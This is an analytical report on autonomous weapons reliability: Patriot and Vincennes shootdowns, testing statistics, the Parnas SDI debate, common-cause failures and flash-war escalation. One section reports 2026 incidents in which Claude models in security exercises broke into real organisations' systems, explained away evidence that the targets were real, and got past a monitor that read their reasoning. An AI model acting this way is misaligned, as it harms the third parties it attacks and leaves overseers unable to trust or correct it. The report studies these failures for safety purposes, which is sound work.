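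The number of friendly aircraft also made mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same month, more than 4,000 per missile. Patriots shot down only two of these aircraft, or one for every 20,500 missions, but those two made up 18% of the Patriots' 11 engagements.

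With 900 incoming missiles and the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%. The board noted that a largely automatic procedure and a habit of trusting the software are suited to heavy missile attacks, which the crews in Iraq did not face. So a state that prepares its weapon for a huge attack should not leave it in that mode while waiting for the attack.

The board wanted operators to have more control over what a Patriot does. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably. Ding adds that even experienced operators would have had little time or information to help them overrule the computer. I think these views are compatible, because more control is only useful to an operator who also has the time, training and information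 to use it.

Expert knowledge can make that difference. In a report archived by the AI Incident Database, a witness in a Patriot command post described officers staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

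### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft automatically but could not identify their type, so the crew had to judge it themselves. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the system's data were accurate.

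The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, inside Iranian waters according to Ding, when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A crew member picked up an IFF code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The operator had first pointed the equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so the code may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the identification.

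The airliner kept approaching and did not answer radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. About 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although Aegis data showed it climbing.

Ding blames much of this on the design of the display. It did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a battle operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s without success. In another reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received the American aircraft's altitude.

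Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, doubted that the altitude error mattered. He argued that the aircraft was close enough to attack even while climbing, and that signs that it was innocent proved little, since an attacker might fly along a civilian air route to confuse the ship. Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted both statements. But if Crowe was right about the altitude, a better display might not have saved the airliner, because Rogers would have accepted almost nothing as proof that it was harmless.

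### People as a safeguard

The Patriot's computer was wrong and its crews failed to correct it, whereas the Vincennes's Aegis system had the right data but the crew misread them. Having a person make the decision is therefore not enough to prevent a wrongful attack. The Vincennes crew had several times as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but they were also fighting another battle and could not resolve the contradictory information.

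Having more people involved did not help much either. Three other members of the Vincennes crew supported the report that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. A second opinion adds little if it comes from the same screen or announcement as the first, rather than from separate evidence such as a call to air traffic control.

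A fully automatic Vincennes might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so its programmers would have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that approach a ship and ignore warnings. If that rule had been to fire, the result would have been the same.

These cases also don't show how often human judgement works, because investigators write hundreds of pages about a shootdown but usually nothing about an operator's decision not to fire. The technician who ran into the command post may have prevented a shooting, but is known only because a witness happened to be there.

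People were better at preventing the next mistake than at stopping the one in progress. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that war. Hawley points out that this practically removed them from the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. Scharre similarly argues for keeping a person in the loop, because the operator may not prevent the first wrongful attack but can stop the weapon from repeating it.

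### Deception, intrusion and lost links

An enemy who understood the Patriot system's weaknesses could use decoys or false signals to cause shootings similar to the earlier ones, which did not result from enemy deception. Crowe's reasoning about air routes shows that even the possibility of deception can do damage, because behaving normally no longer protects a real airliner once a crew suspects that an enemy might imitate one.

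Image recognition software also makes mistakes that people find hard to anticipate. Scharre describes a 2015 study in which software identified patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, even though it usually recognised ordinary pictures about as well as people do. Newer software may resist those particular patterns, but a high confidence score still doesn't guarantee that it has identified an image as a person would. An operator with a few seconds to decide may have little information besides that score.

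An intruder who takes over the weapon can cause a wrongful attack more directly. Scharre gives a civilian example from 2015, when two hackers showed that they could remotely control the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. A military system should be better protected, but it will also face better-funded attackers.

A lost link is dangerous mainly because it removes the chance to correct some other error. Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack vehicles at a crossroads, and a jammer then cuts the connection. The soldiers drive away and a convoy of refugees arrives. The operator may learn this from another source but can no longer call off the drone, which does whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses contact. If it turns back, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, it may attack the convoy. Armed forces that want autonomous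 weapons to overcome jamming will be tempted to have them carry on.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to stop a small failure from spreading. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

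Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest, as with the Patriot launchers on standby. It is also unclear who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires central control so that someone can act at once, but complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot, who understand what is happening, and an organisation cannot easily have both.

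Ding gives an example from 1979, when American computers falsely reported a large Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Someone had fed training data into the system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for that combination.

"Inevitable" here means inevitable over a long enough period. Suppose a weapon has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident on each mission. The chance of at least one accident is about 1% over 100 missions and 63% over 10,000. Perrow's argument is a strong reason against operating such a weapon every day for years, but a weaker one against using it once in an emergency. This defence of a single use is limited because nobody knows the true chance of an accident for a weapon that has never fought, and its first battle may contain many of the conditions that its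 designers missed.

Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shooting better than the Tornado shooting. In the F/A-18 case, the false track and the misunderstood order combined in a way that few people would have predicted. But before the Tornado was shot down, exercises had repeatedly shown that IFF performed poorly, and testers had found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Calling the Tornado's loss inevitable would excuse people who knew about these faults and did not correct them.

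Ding's own explanation starts much earlier, with how armed forces buy software. They usually fix the requirements at the start and let operators try the product only near the end, when changes are expensive. According to a study of military aviation accidents that Ding cites, 70–90% of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage. This explains the missing altitude indicator on the Vincennes well but the false tracks less well, because operators might not have discovered those even in early trials.

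### Organisations with few accidents

The main reply to Perrow comes from researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations. Air traffic controllers, nuclear submarine crews and aircraft carrier deck crews handle dangerous, complicated systems with few serious accidents. The researchers attribute this to habits such as reporting small errors, expecting surprises, and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Some scholars recommend the same habits for units that operate autonomous weapons.

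This record disproves the idea that complex systems must fail often, though not Perrow's claim that they will fail eventually. It is also hard to copy. Hawley says Patriot units did not meet the standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017, partly because the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. The habits can also lead to accidents. Researchers in this tradition value experienced operators who bypass procedures when safety requires it, but in 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain switched the steering system to a backup mode that lacked some of its safeguards, and the ship then hit a tanker, killing ten sailors.

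The reply is weaker when there is an enemy. Air traffic controllers can learn from small errors because tomorrow's traffic resembles today's, but an enemy changes tactics once the defenders have adapted. An enemy also tries to create the rare conditions in which a system fails, so a low failure rate in peacetime is weak evidence of a low rate in war. Ding points out that many of the military operations in these studies, such as non-combat flying, kept other goals from competing with safety. In battle, defenders must weigh safety against stopping the attack.

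Perhaps the most important difference is that most of these organisations can make things safer by stopping. A carrier can wave off a bad landing, and an air traffic controller can keep an aircraft waiting. A Patriot crew that waits may save a Tornado, but if the object is a missile, the crew may die.

The reply still has some force, because Iraq had not caused the worst faults behind the Tornado's loss, and a more careful organisation could have corrected them before the war. An enemy makes high reliability harder to achieve, but that does not excuse a state for tolerating faults it already knows about.

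### What AI agents did in 2026

The Patriot follows fixed rules. Newer AI agents interpret instructions and work out their own steps, so they can fail in a different way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases involving Anthropic's Claude models. In security exercises, the models had to break into a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

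One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the original evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model evidently could interpret the evidence but did so badly in the middle of its task.

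In one of the other cases, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. In another, an unreleased model investigated whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and later realised its mistake and stopped. When the researchers reran that case, the model carried on in most runs.

In July, Anthropic said the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves, and describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness. Accurate instructions would correct an honest misunderstanding, but they may not be enough to stop a model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

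Supervising such a model by reading its reasoning can also fail. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. This resembles automation bias, except that the supervisor was also a machine. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably when Anthropic tested them. The company's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

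These findings are much more relevant to cyberweapons run by AI agents, and to military software that plans attacks from written orders, than to weapons that don't reason about whether their mission is real, such as a Patriot or a drone that compares camera images with stored shapes. An AI agent or planning system might receive an order to attack, find signs that the target is wrong, and explain them away. This could happen without haste or enemy deception, since each run in Anthropic's study involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work and no enemy was trying to deceive the models.

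Four incidents also support only limited conclusions. The models had been told to carry out an attack and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. They pursued only their assigned task and did not try to hide what they did. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious, although in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but an armed force could hardly accept a weapon that ignored signs of a mistaken target in three out of ten such situations.

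## What testing can show before the weapon is used

If a state tests a weapon 1,000 times and it never attacks the wrong target, the weapon may be safe, or it may have a fault too rare to have appeared yet. The state cannot tell which is true from the tests, but it can use them to estimate an upper limit on how common the fault could be.

### Counting clean tests

If a weapon has a chance *p* of making a wrongful attack in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a wrongful attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A weapon that makes a wrongful attack in 1% of trials would complete 1,000 trials without one only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record practically rules out that rate. At a rate of 0.1%, it would have a clean record 37% of the time, so the same record is little evidence against that rate.

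Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" works well for more than about 30 trials.

| Trials without a wrongful attack | Highest failure rate still plausible | Wrongful attacks this would mean in 10,000 |
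|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate of wrongful attacks may be far below the upper limit estimated from the trials, but the trials alone can't establish that. A single wrongful attack in 1,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.47%. If engineers correct the fault, they can't simply add new trials to the earlier total, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the weapon.

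Drug researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Weapon testers who record only where the warhead lands will not notice if a drone locked on to a bus for two seconds before switching to the right target.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers fly a drone 50 times over each of 20 landscapes, and whether it fails depends entirely on the landscape. The 1,000 missions then test only 20 distinct cases, so even if none of them fails, a failure rate of up to 14% is still plausible.

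### How war differs from a test

The rule assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of situations in battle as in the trials. The TFL-1 guidance module passed all 10 of its trials, which would normally suggest a failure rate of 26% at most, but it failed in about half of its first 20 uses in battle. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, so battle was probably harder than the trials.

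Testers can make trials harder by adding jamming, smoke, decoys and civilian traffic, but they can add only what they have thought of. A test of a single Patriot battery, for instance, could not have revealed the interference between radars that led to Nathan White's death.

The rule also assumes that dangerous situations arise by chance, whereas an enemy looks for them. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a certain pattern of netting for a missile launcher, and the pattern turns up by chance in one attack out of 10,000. The drone has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 trials. But an enemy that discovers the flaw can hang the netting wherever it wants the drone to strike, and the drone may then fail almost every time.

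An enemy might manipulate a weapon to harm someone other than its owner. In a June letter to the defense secretary about rewriting Directive 3000.09, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded American weapons to cause friendly-fire or civilian deaths, because the United States could lose access to bases abroad as a result.

The usual precaution is to have a "red team" play the enemy and search for flaws. This finds more flaws than random trials do, but because the team's tests aren't random, the rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a team searches for a month and finds nothing, the state learns only that any remaining flaws would take this team more than a month to find.

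### Weapons that change after the test

Test results describe the version of the weapon that was tested. Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stay the same until someone replaces or retrains them, but continual learning systems keep updating themselves after deployment. Homeland Security Newswire points out that approval of a weapon with such a system becomes less meaningful as the weapon keeps learning, because it may behave in ways that nobody has tested.

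An enemy can also influence what the weapon learns, for example by parking launchers beside buses for several weeks, until the weapon starts treating a bus as a sign that a launcher is near. If each drone learns from its own experience, 500 drones that were identical when bought may soon differ from one another, and testers will learn less and less about the rest by testing one.

Stopping the weapon from learning in the field would leave it outdated as the enemy changes tactics. It would be better to collect data in battle, retrain the software at a base, and test the new version before sending it out. Engineers can rerun thousands of old tests in simulation overnight. This would reveal whether the weapon has lost an ability, but not whether it has picked up a bad habit that none of the old tests covers.

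No one has reported that the self-guiding drones that made news in 2026 learned during battle, so continual learning is more a problem for future weapons than for those already in use.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", needed software to detect a massive Soviet attack, tell warheads from decoys, and direct weapons at the warheads, all with almost no human help. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, resigned from the programme's computing panel in 1985. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that the panel paid its nine members $1,000 a day.

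In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software for such a system before its first real use. He had no general objection to weapons research.

Software that aims weapons must include assumptions about its targets, such as how they move and how to detect them in noisy sensor data. But the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. It could also destroy or jam parts of the missile shield, so the programmers could not know which sensors and computers would still be working. A realistic test was impossible because only a full nuclear attack would provide the right conditions. The battle would also be over before anyone could find and correct an error.

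The last point mattered because, in Parnas's experience, military software became reliable only after programmers corrected it in the field. They flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and during the Vietnam War they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. Parnas concluded that without such corrections, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

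Engineers can trust a bridge without 30,000 trials because slightly more weight makes it bend only slightly more, so calculation and a few well-chosen tests also cover the loads in between. Parnas explained that software doesn't behave this way, because a tiny change in the input can make a program do something completely different. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence about even a very similar case. Mathematical proof can't solve this problem, because it can only establish that a program meets its specification, and in this case nobody knew enough about the attack to write the right specification.

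Charles Seitz, a panel member who did not resign, argued against Parnas in a debate at MIT. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) sets out both arguments. Seitz thought the solution was to structure the system as a hierarchy, which engineers understand well. He argued that they could divide the shield into modules, each responsible for part of the battle, with higher levels coordinating them. They could then build and test each module separately.

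A draft reply from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy (SAILDART archive, 1985) said that the work might require new testing methods, but that "a determined effort by first class people" had excellent chances of success.

Modules make software easier to build and test, but Parnas had already recommended them and had warned that even well-built modules can interact in unexpected ways. The programmers also would not have known what the enemy's decoys looked like, however well they structured the software. Bowyer concludes that Seitz did not refute the technical argument, because Seitz explained how to build the shield but not how to find out whether it would work.

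The two also had different goals. Parnas took Reagan's "impotent and obsolete" literally, while Seitz emphasised the same speech's call for research to *begin* to eliminate the threat. A shield that might stop half the missiles could satisfy Seitz but not Parnas. Donald Rumsfeld later argued that even a missile defence that did not work properly would make an enemy hesitate.

That argument for an unreliable missile shield is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon that attacks people on the ground. A shield that misses leaves the state roughly where it would have been without one, apart from the cost and any false confidence, but a drone swarm that attacks a town by mistake leaves the state worse off than if it had not used the swarm.

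### What later missile defences prove

Later American plans were for defence against a handful of missiles rather than thousands. Bowyer notes that most people find it easier to imagine a reliable defence against such a small attack, because engineers can build in enough spare capacity for the system to work even when parts of it fail.

The early results were still poor. Bowyer quotes an assessment from around 2001 that the United States had attempted 20 interceptions by direct collision in 15 years and succeeded in six. None of the tests had made serious use of decoys or evasive manoeuvres. When a whistle-blower accused the contractor TRW of exaggerating its software's ability to tell warheads from decoys, reviewers found that the software worked properly, but only if the Pentagon had the right information about the enemy's warheads and decoys, which was the same weakness Parnas had identified.

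Defences against shorter-range missiles and rockets have done much better. The Patriots stopped nearly every missile they engaged in Iraq in 2003, and Israel's Iron Dome has intercepted rockets in many real attacks. Their success shows that automatic missile defence can work, which Parnas did not dispute.

The record of missile defense systems does not show that a state can trust a weapon on first use. These systems have a narrow task, and their engineers have had years to correct them between battles, yet the Patriot still failed in 1991 and 2003. A state with a new weapon for a single great emergency is closer to the position Parnas described than to Israel's.

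### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and its largest military customer, the US Department of Defense, fell out over whether Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and over who should decide. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military use banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department, which the government now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

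Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule such weapons out for good and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department of War on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

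Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department needed unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces Hegseth's statement and quotes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" with hidden biases.

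Both sides had doubts about the model. Anthropic thought it might fail in a weapon regardless of anyone's intentions, and Michael worried about what Anthropic might do to it. Hegseth had called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting three days before breaking with it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found little support for Michael's fears. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model doesn't change by itself. The department and outside cloud companies test every new version before use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The government did not explain in the record why those tests would fail to detect drift or bias.

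Under this arrangement, Anthropic knows how it trained the model and what failures it has seen, but can't see how the armed forces use it. The department, which didn't build the model, knows the missions and can test for them, but neither side can realistically test how the model would perform in a war that hasn't happened.

Hegseth's argument is strongest on accountability. An elected government answers for a war, and a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department. But a lawful order doesn't make a weapon reliable, and the weapon may still carry out the attack incorrectly. A supplier that expects this can reasonably refuse to sell, and the department can buy from someone else.

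Later events weakened both positions. The break-ins by Claude models during security exercises support Amodei's view that such models are not ready to run weapons. But they also surprised Anthropic, which casts doubt on how well the company knows its models' weaknesses.

The courts have ruled on how the government punished Anthropic, not on whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons. The government declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two different laws. On August 27 the California court struck down one of these designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

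On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive or deceptive acts. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. The ruling still lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

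On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

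### What gradual use can add

A state can learn more by first using the weapon on a small scale, in places where a mistake would do little harm. Gradual use exposes the weapon to real weather, real crews and a real enemy, and lets engineers correct faults between missions, as Parnas thought they must. Similarly, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that some side effects come to light only after a drug goes on general sale, because trials include too few patients to reveal them.

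Common faults tend to appear before rare ones. For example, a weapon might have one fault that kills one bystander in every 100 missions on average and another that kills 1,000 bystanders at once in one mission out of 10,000. After 500 missions, the state will probably have seen about five deaths from the common fault, and there is a 95% chance that it will have seen none from the rare one. In that case it would estimate about 0.01 deaths per mission, when the true expected number is 0.11.

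If the engineers then correct the common fault, the expected toll falls by only 9%, from 0.11 deaths per mission to 0.10. The weapon will probably go a long time without an accident, and the commanders will feel that they have made it safe. Even after 500 missions without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean an average of six deaths per mission. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such missions, and the state might discover the fault only when it causes a disaster during one of them.

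Near misses can give an earlier warning. If a supervisor stops a drone from attacking a bus and someone reports it, the state learns about the fault without anyone dying. This works only when people can see what the weapon is doing, and the ten drones in Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account sent back no video. Near misses are also less useful against an enemy who discovers a flaw during the trial period and saves it for the main battle.

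Some large failures can't happen while the weapon is in limited use. Ten drones over an empty field will not jam each other's sensors, run short of radio channels or react to hundreds of neighbours. A state that goes from ten drones to a thousand of the same model is in some respects using a new weapon.

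## How one error becomes many

If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once, its operators can investigate the mistake and correct it. They may be too late if the drone repeats the attack until it runs out of ammunition, or if a thousand identical drones make the same mistake at once. The enemy's automatic weapons may then fire back before anyone on either side understands what happened.

### Counting the wrongful attacks

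According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential depends on how heavily armed it is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long its operators take to stop it. Identical weapons probably share any software flaw, so Scharre thinks armed forces should add up the damage potential of every unit operating at the same time instead of judging each one separately.

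Leaving aside the size of the warhead, a simple formula gives the number of wrongful attacks:

*wrongful attacks = units sharing the flaw × the smaller of (attack rate × time until someone stops it) and (magazine size)*

Suppose 50 drones share a flaw, each makes two attacks a minute, and their operators need five minutes to stop them. Each drone has time for 10 attacks, so together they make 500. If each drone carries only four rounds, the total is 200. Both totals are upper limits, because some attacks may be correct and the drones may not always find something to attack.

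With four rounds each, the drones run out of ammunition after two minutes. Cutting the operators' reaction time from five minutes to three would therefore prevent no wrongful attacks, but cutting it to one minute would halve their number to 100.

The same drones could instead wait for a person's approval before each attack. If the first wrongful attack alerts the operators, they stop approving more, and the total may be as low as one. A single careless operator who approves every attack, taking 10 seconds for each, would allow only 30 in five minutes. But 50 careless operators, one for each drone, could keep up, and the total would be the same as without approval. Approval therefore limits the damage if operators notice the error, or if there are too few operators to approve attacks quickly.

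The Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so it can hit at most one wrong target. Scharre contrasts it with an imaginary radar-hunting drone that carries several missiles and returns to base. That drone could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, possibly roaming thousands of miles, and attack one wrong target after another. Even a drone that never fires can cause trouble if it ignores commands, because soldiers would have to avoid the area as if it were mined. Scharre likens such a drone to a mad guard dog, a comparison he credits to the disarmament researcher John Borrie.

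The formula does not apply to a self-spreading cyberweapon, because it has no magazine and the number of copies keeps growing. If the copies double every 10 minutes, operators who need an hour to react will face 64 times as many as when they started.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Suppose a state launches 1,000 drones at a time, and each drone has a 0.1% chance of failing and attacking the wrong side. On average, one drone fails per launch. If the faults are independent, such as a cracked sensor in one drone and a loose wire in another, most launches will have two failures or fewer.

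Now suppose that instead of individual faults, the drones share a software flaw that an unusual condition triggers in one launch out of 1,000. The average is still one failure per launch, but nothing goes wrong in 999 launches and every drone fails in the other one.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per launch | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99.9% |
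| Chance that ten or more fail together | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The average error rate is 0.1% for both fleets, so it doesn't show this difference. The fleet with the shared flaw may look safer for a long time. After 500 launches, the fleet with independent faults will have had about 500 failures, while the fleet with the shared flaw has a 61% chance of having had none.

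Real weapons have both independent and shared faults. If nine-tenths of each drone's risk came from independent faults and one-tenth from a shared flaw, the average would still be one failure per launch. But the whole fleet would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together, about 900 times the chance of ten independent failures.

Two fleets of autonomous weapons can make the same number of wrongful attacks on average over many launches, even if the failures are spread out in one fleet and simultaneous in the other. Failures that come one at a time leave people time to withdraw or repair the weapon, but a thousand at once could lose a battle or start a war.

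Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw or event makes many units fail together. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima nuclear power plant, which had 13 backup generators. The tsunami that followed was more than 40 feet high, according to Scharre, and it poured over a 30-foot wall and disabled 12 of the generators. Having 13 generators was little safer than having one, because the same wave could reach most of them. The eight F-22s whose computers shut down at the international date line also failed together, because all eight were running the same software.

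Training can create a shared flaw in people too, since many Patriot crews might have accepted the same false alarm. But engineers can correct a flaw in 1,000 drones with one update if they can reach them, while retraining 1,000 soldiers takes much longer.

The 1 in 1,000 chance in the example applies only if the triggering condition arises by accident. An enemy that learned how to produce that condition could make the whole fleet fail at once.

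The worst result for the weapon's owner would be mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side. This has never happened, but Scharre argues that it could have happened with the Patriot if nobody had been able to stop it. The 2003 war involved 60 Patriot batteries. The interference behind the F/A-18 shooting was rare, but the error behind the Tornado shooting could well have recurred, and Patriot crews had repeatedly "shot down" friendly aircraft in training.

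### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost nearly 10% of its value in a few minutes. According to US regulators' first report, which Scharre summarises, the fall began when an automated program took 20 minutes to carry out a large sale that would normally have taken several hours. Other programs, which trade much faster than people can, reacted to the sale and made prices fall even faster.

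Researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 the US Justice Department indicted a London trader for manipulating the market with trading algorithms. An official at one of the regulators said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. The crash probably had several causes. If manipulation was one of them, the crash also shows that people can learn to exploit the predictable reactions of automatic systems.

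Regulators responded with measures including circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too quickly. They did not stop sudden falls from starting. Scharre reports that a handful of circuit breakers tripped on an average day, and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. But a halt can end a fall before it spreads, and gives people time to find out what is happening.

A stock exchange can stop all its traders at once without their consent, so none of them loses by being the first to stop. No authority can do this in a war. Each side can stop only its own weapons, and it puts itself in danger if the other side keeps firing.

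Asking the enemy for an explanation may not help. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Soviet leaders could have called Washington on the hotline, but Scharre points out that the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

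### How a flash war could develop

A flash war is an escalation in which opposing automatic systems react to each other too fast for people to step in. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the dangers that writers on military AI expect from the speed of autonomous weapons.

Launching a Harpy amounts to deciding to attack, because it can't return, but a reusable armed drone can patrol a disputed area during a crisis. Scharre warns that if such a drone is allowed to choose its own targets, its owners may have also handed over the decision to start a war. The drone might correctly identify an enemy ship and attack it when its commanders wanted no shooting.

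What follows a mistaken attack depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose both sides have automatic weapons that answer each attack with 1.5 attacks on average, and each reply takes 10 seconds. One mistaken attack then leads to a reply of about 11 attacks after one minute and almost 1,500 after three minutes, if the ammunition lasts, so a commander who needs three minutes to understand the situation will face a large battle.

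If each side instead answered with half as many attacks as it suffered, the exchange would die out after about two attacks in total, however fast the weapons were. A flash war therefore requires both speed and replies stronger than the attacks that provoke them. If the replies escalate, speed determines how far the fighting goes before people can stop it.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that several things helped contain Cold War crises in smaller countries, including that people had hours to make decisions and that the great powers were distant enough from their allies to hold back. It expects autonomous systems to weaken both of these safeguards, though this is a judgement based on historical cases rather than a measurement.

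### Experiments with simulated crises

There has been no known flash war, so researchers study the danger with wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that included autonomous forces. The speed of these forces led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side does what it intended but provokes a stronger reaction than it wanted. The players also deliberately used different levels of autonomy, and the risk of escalation they created, to signal their resolve. If a player shows resolve by giving weapons more freedom, people will have the least control when the crisis is most dangerous. A single wargame can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

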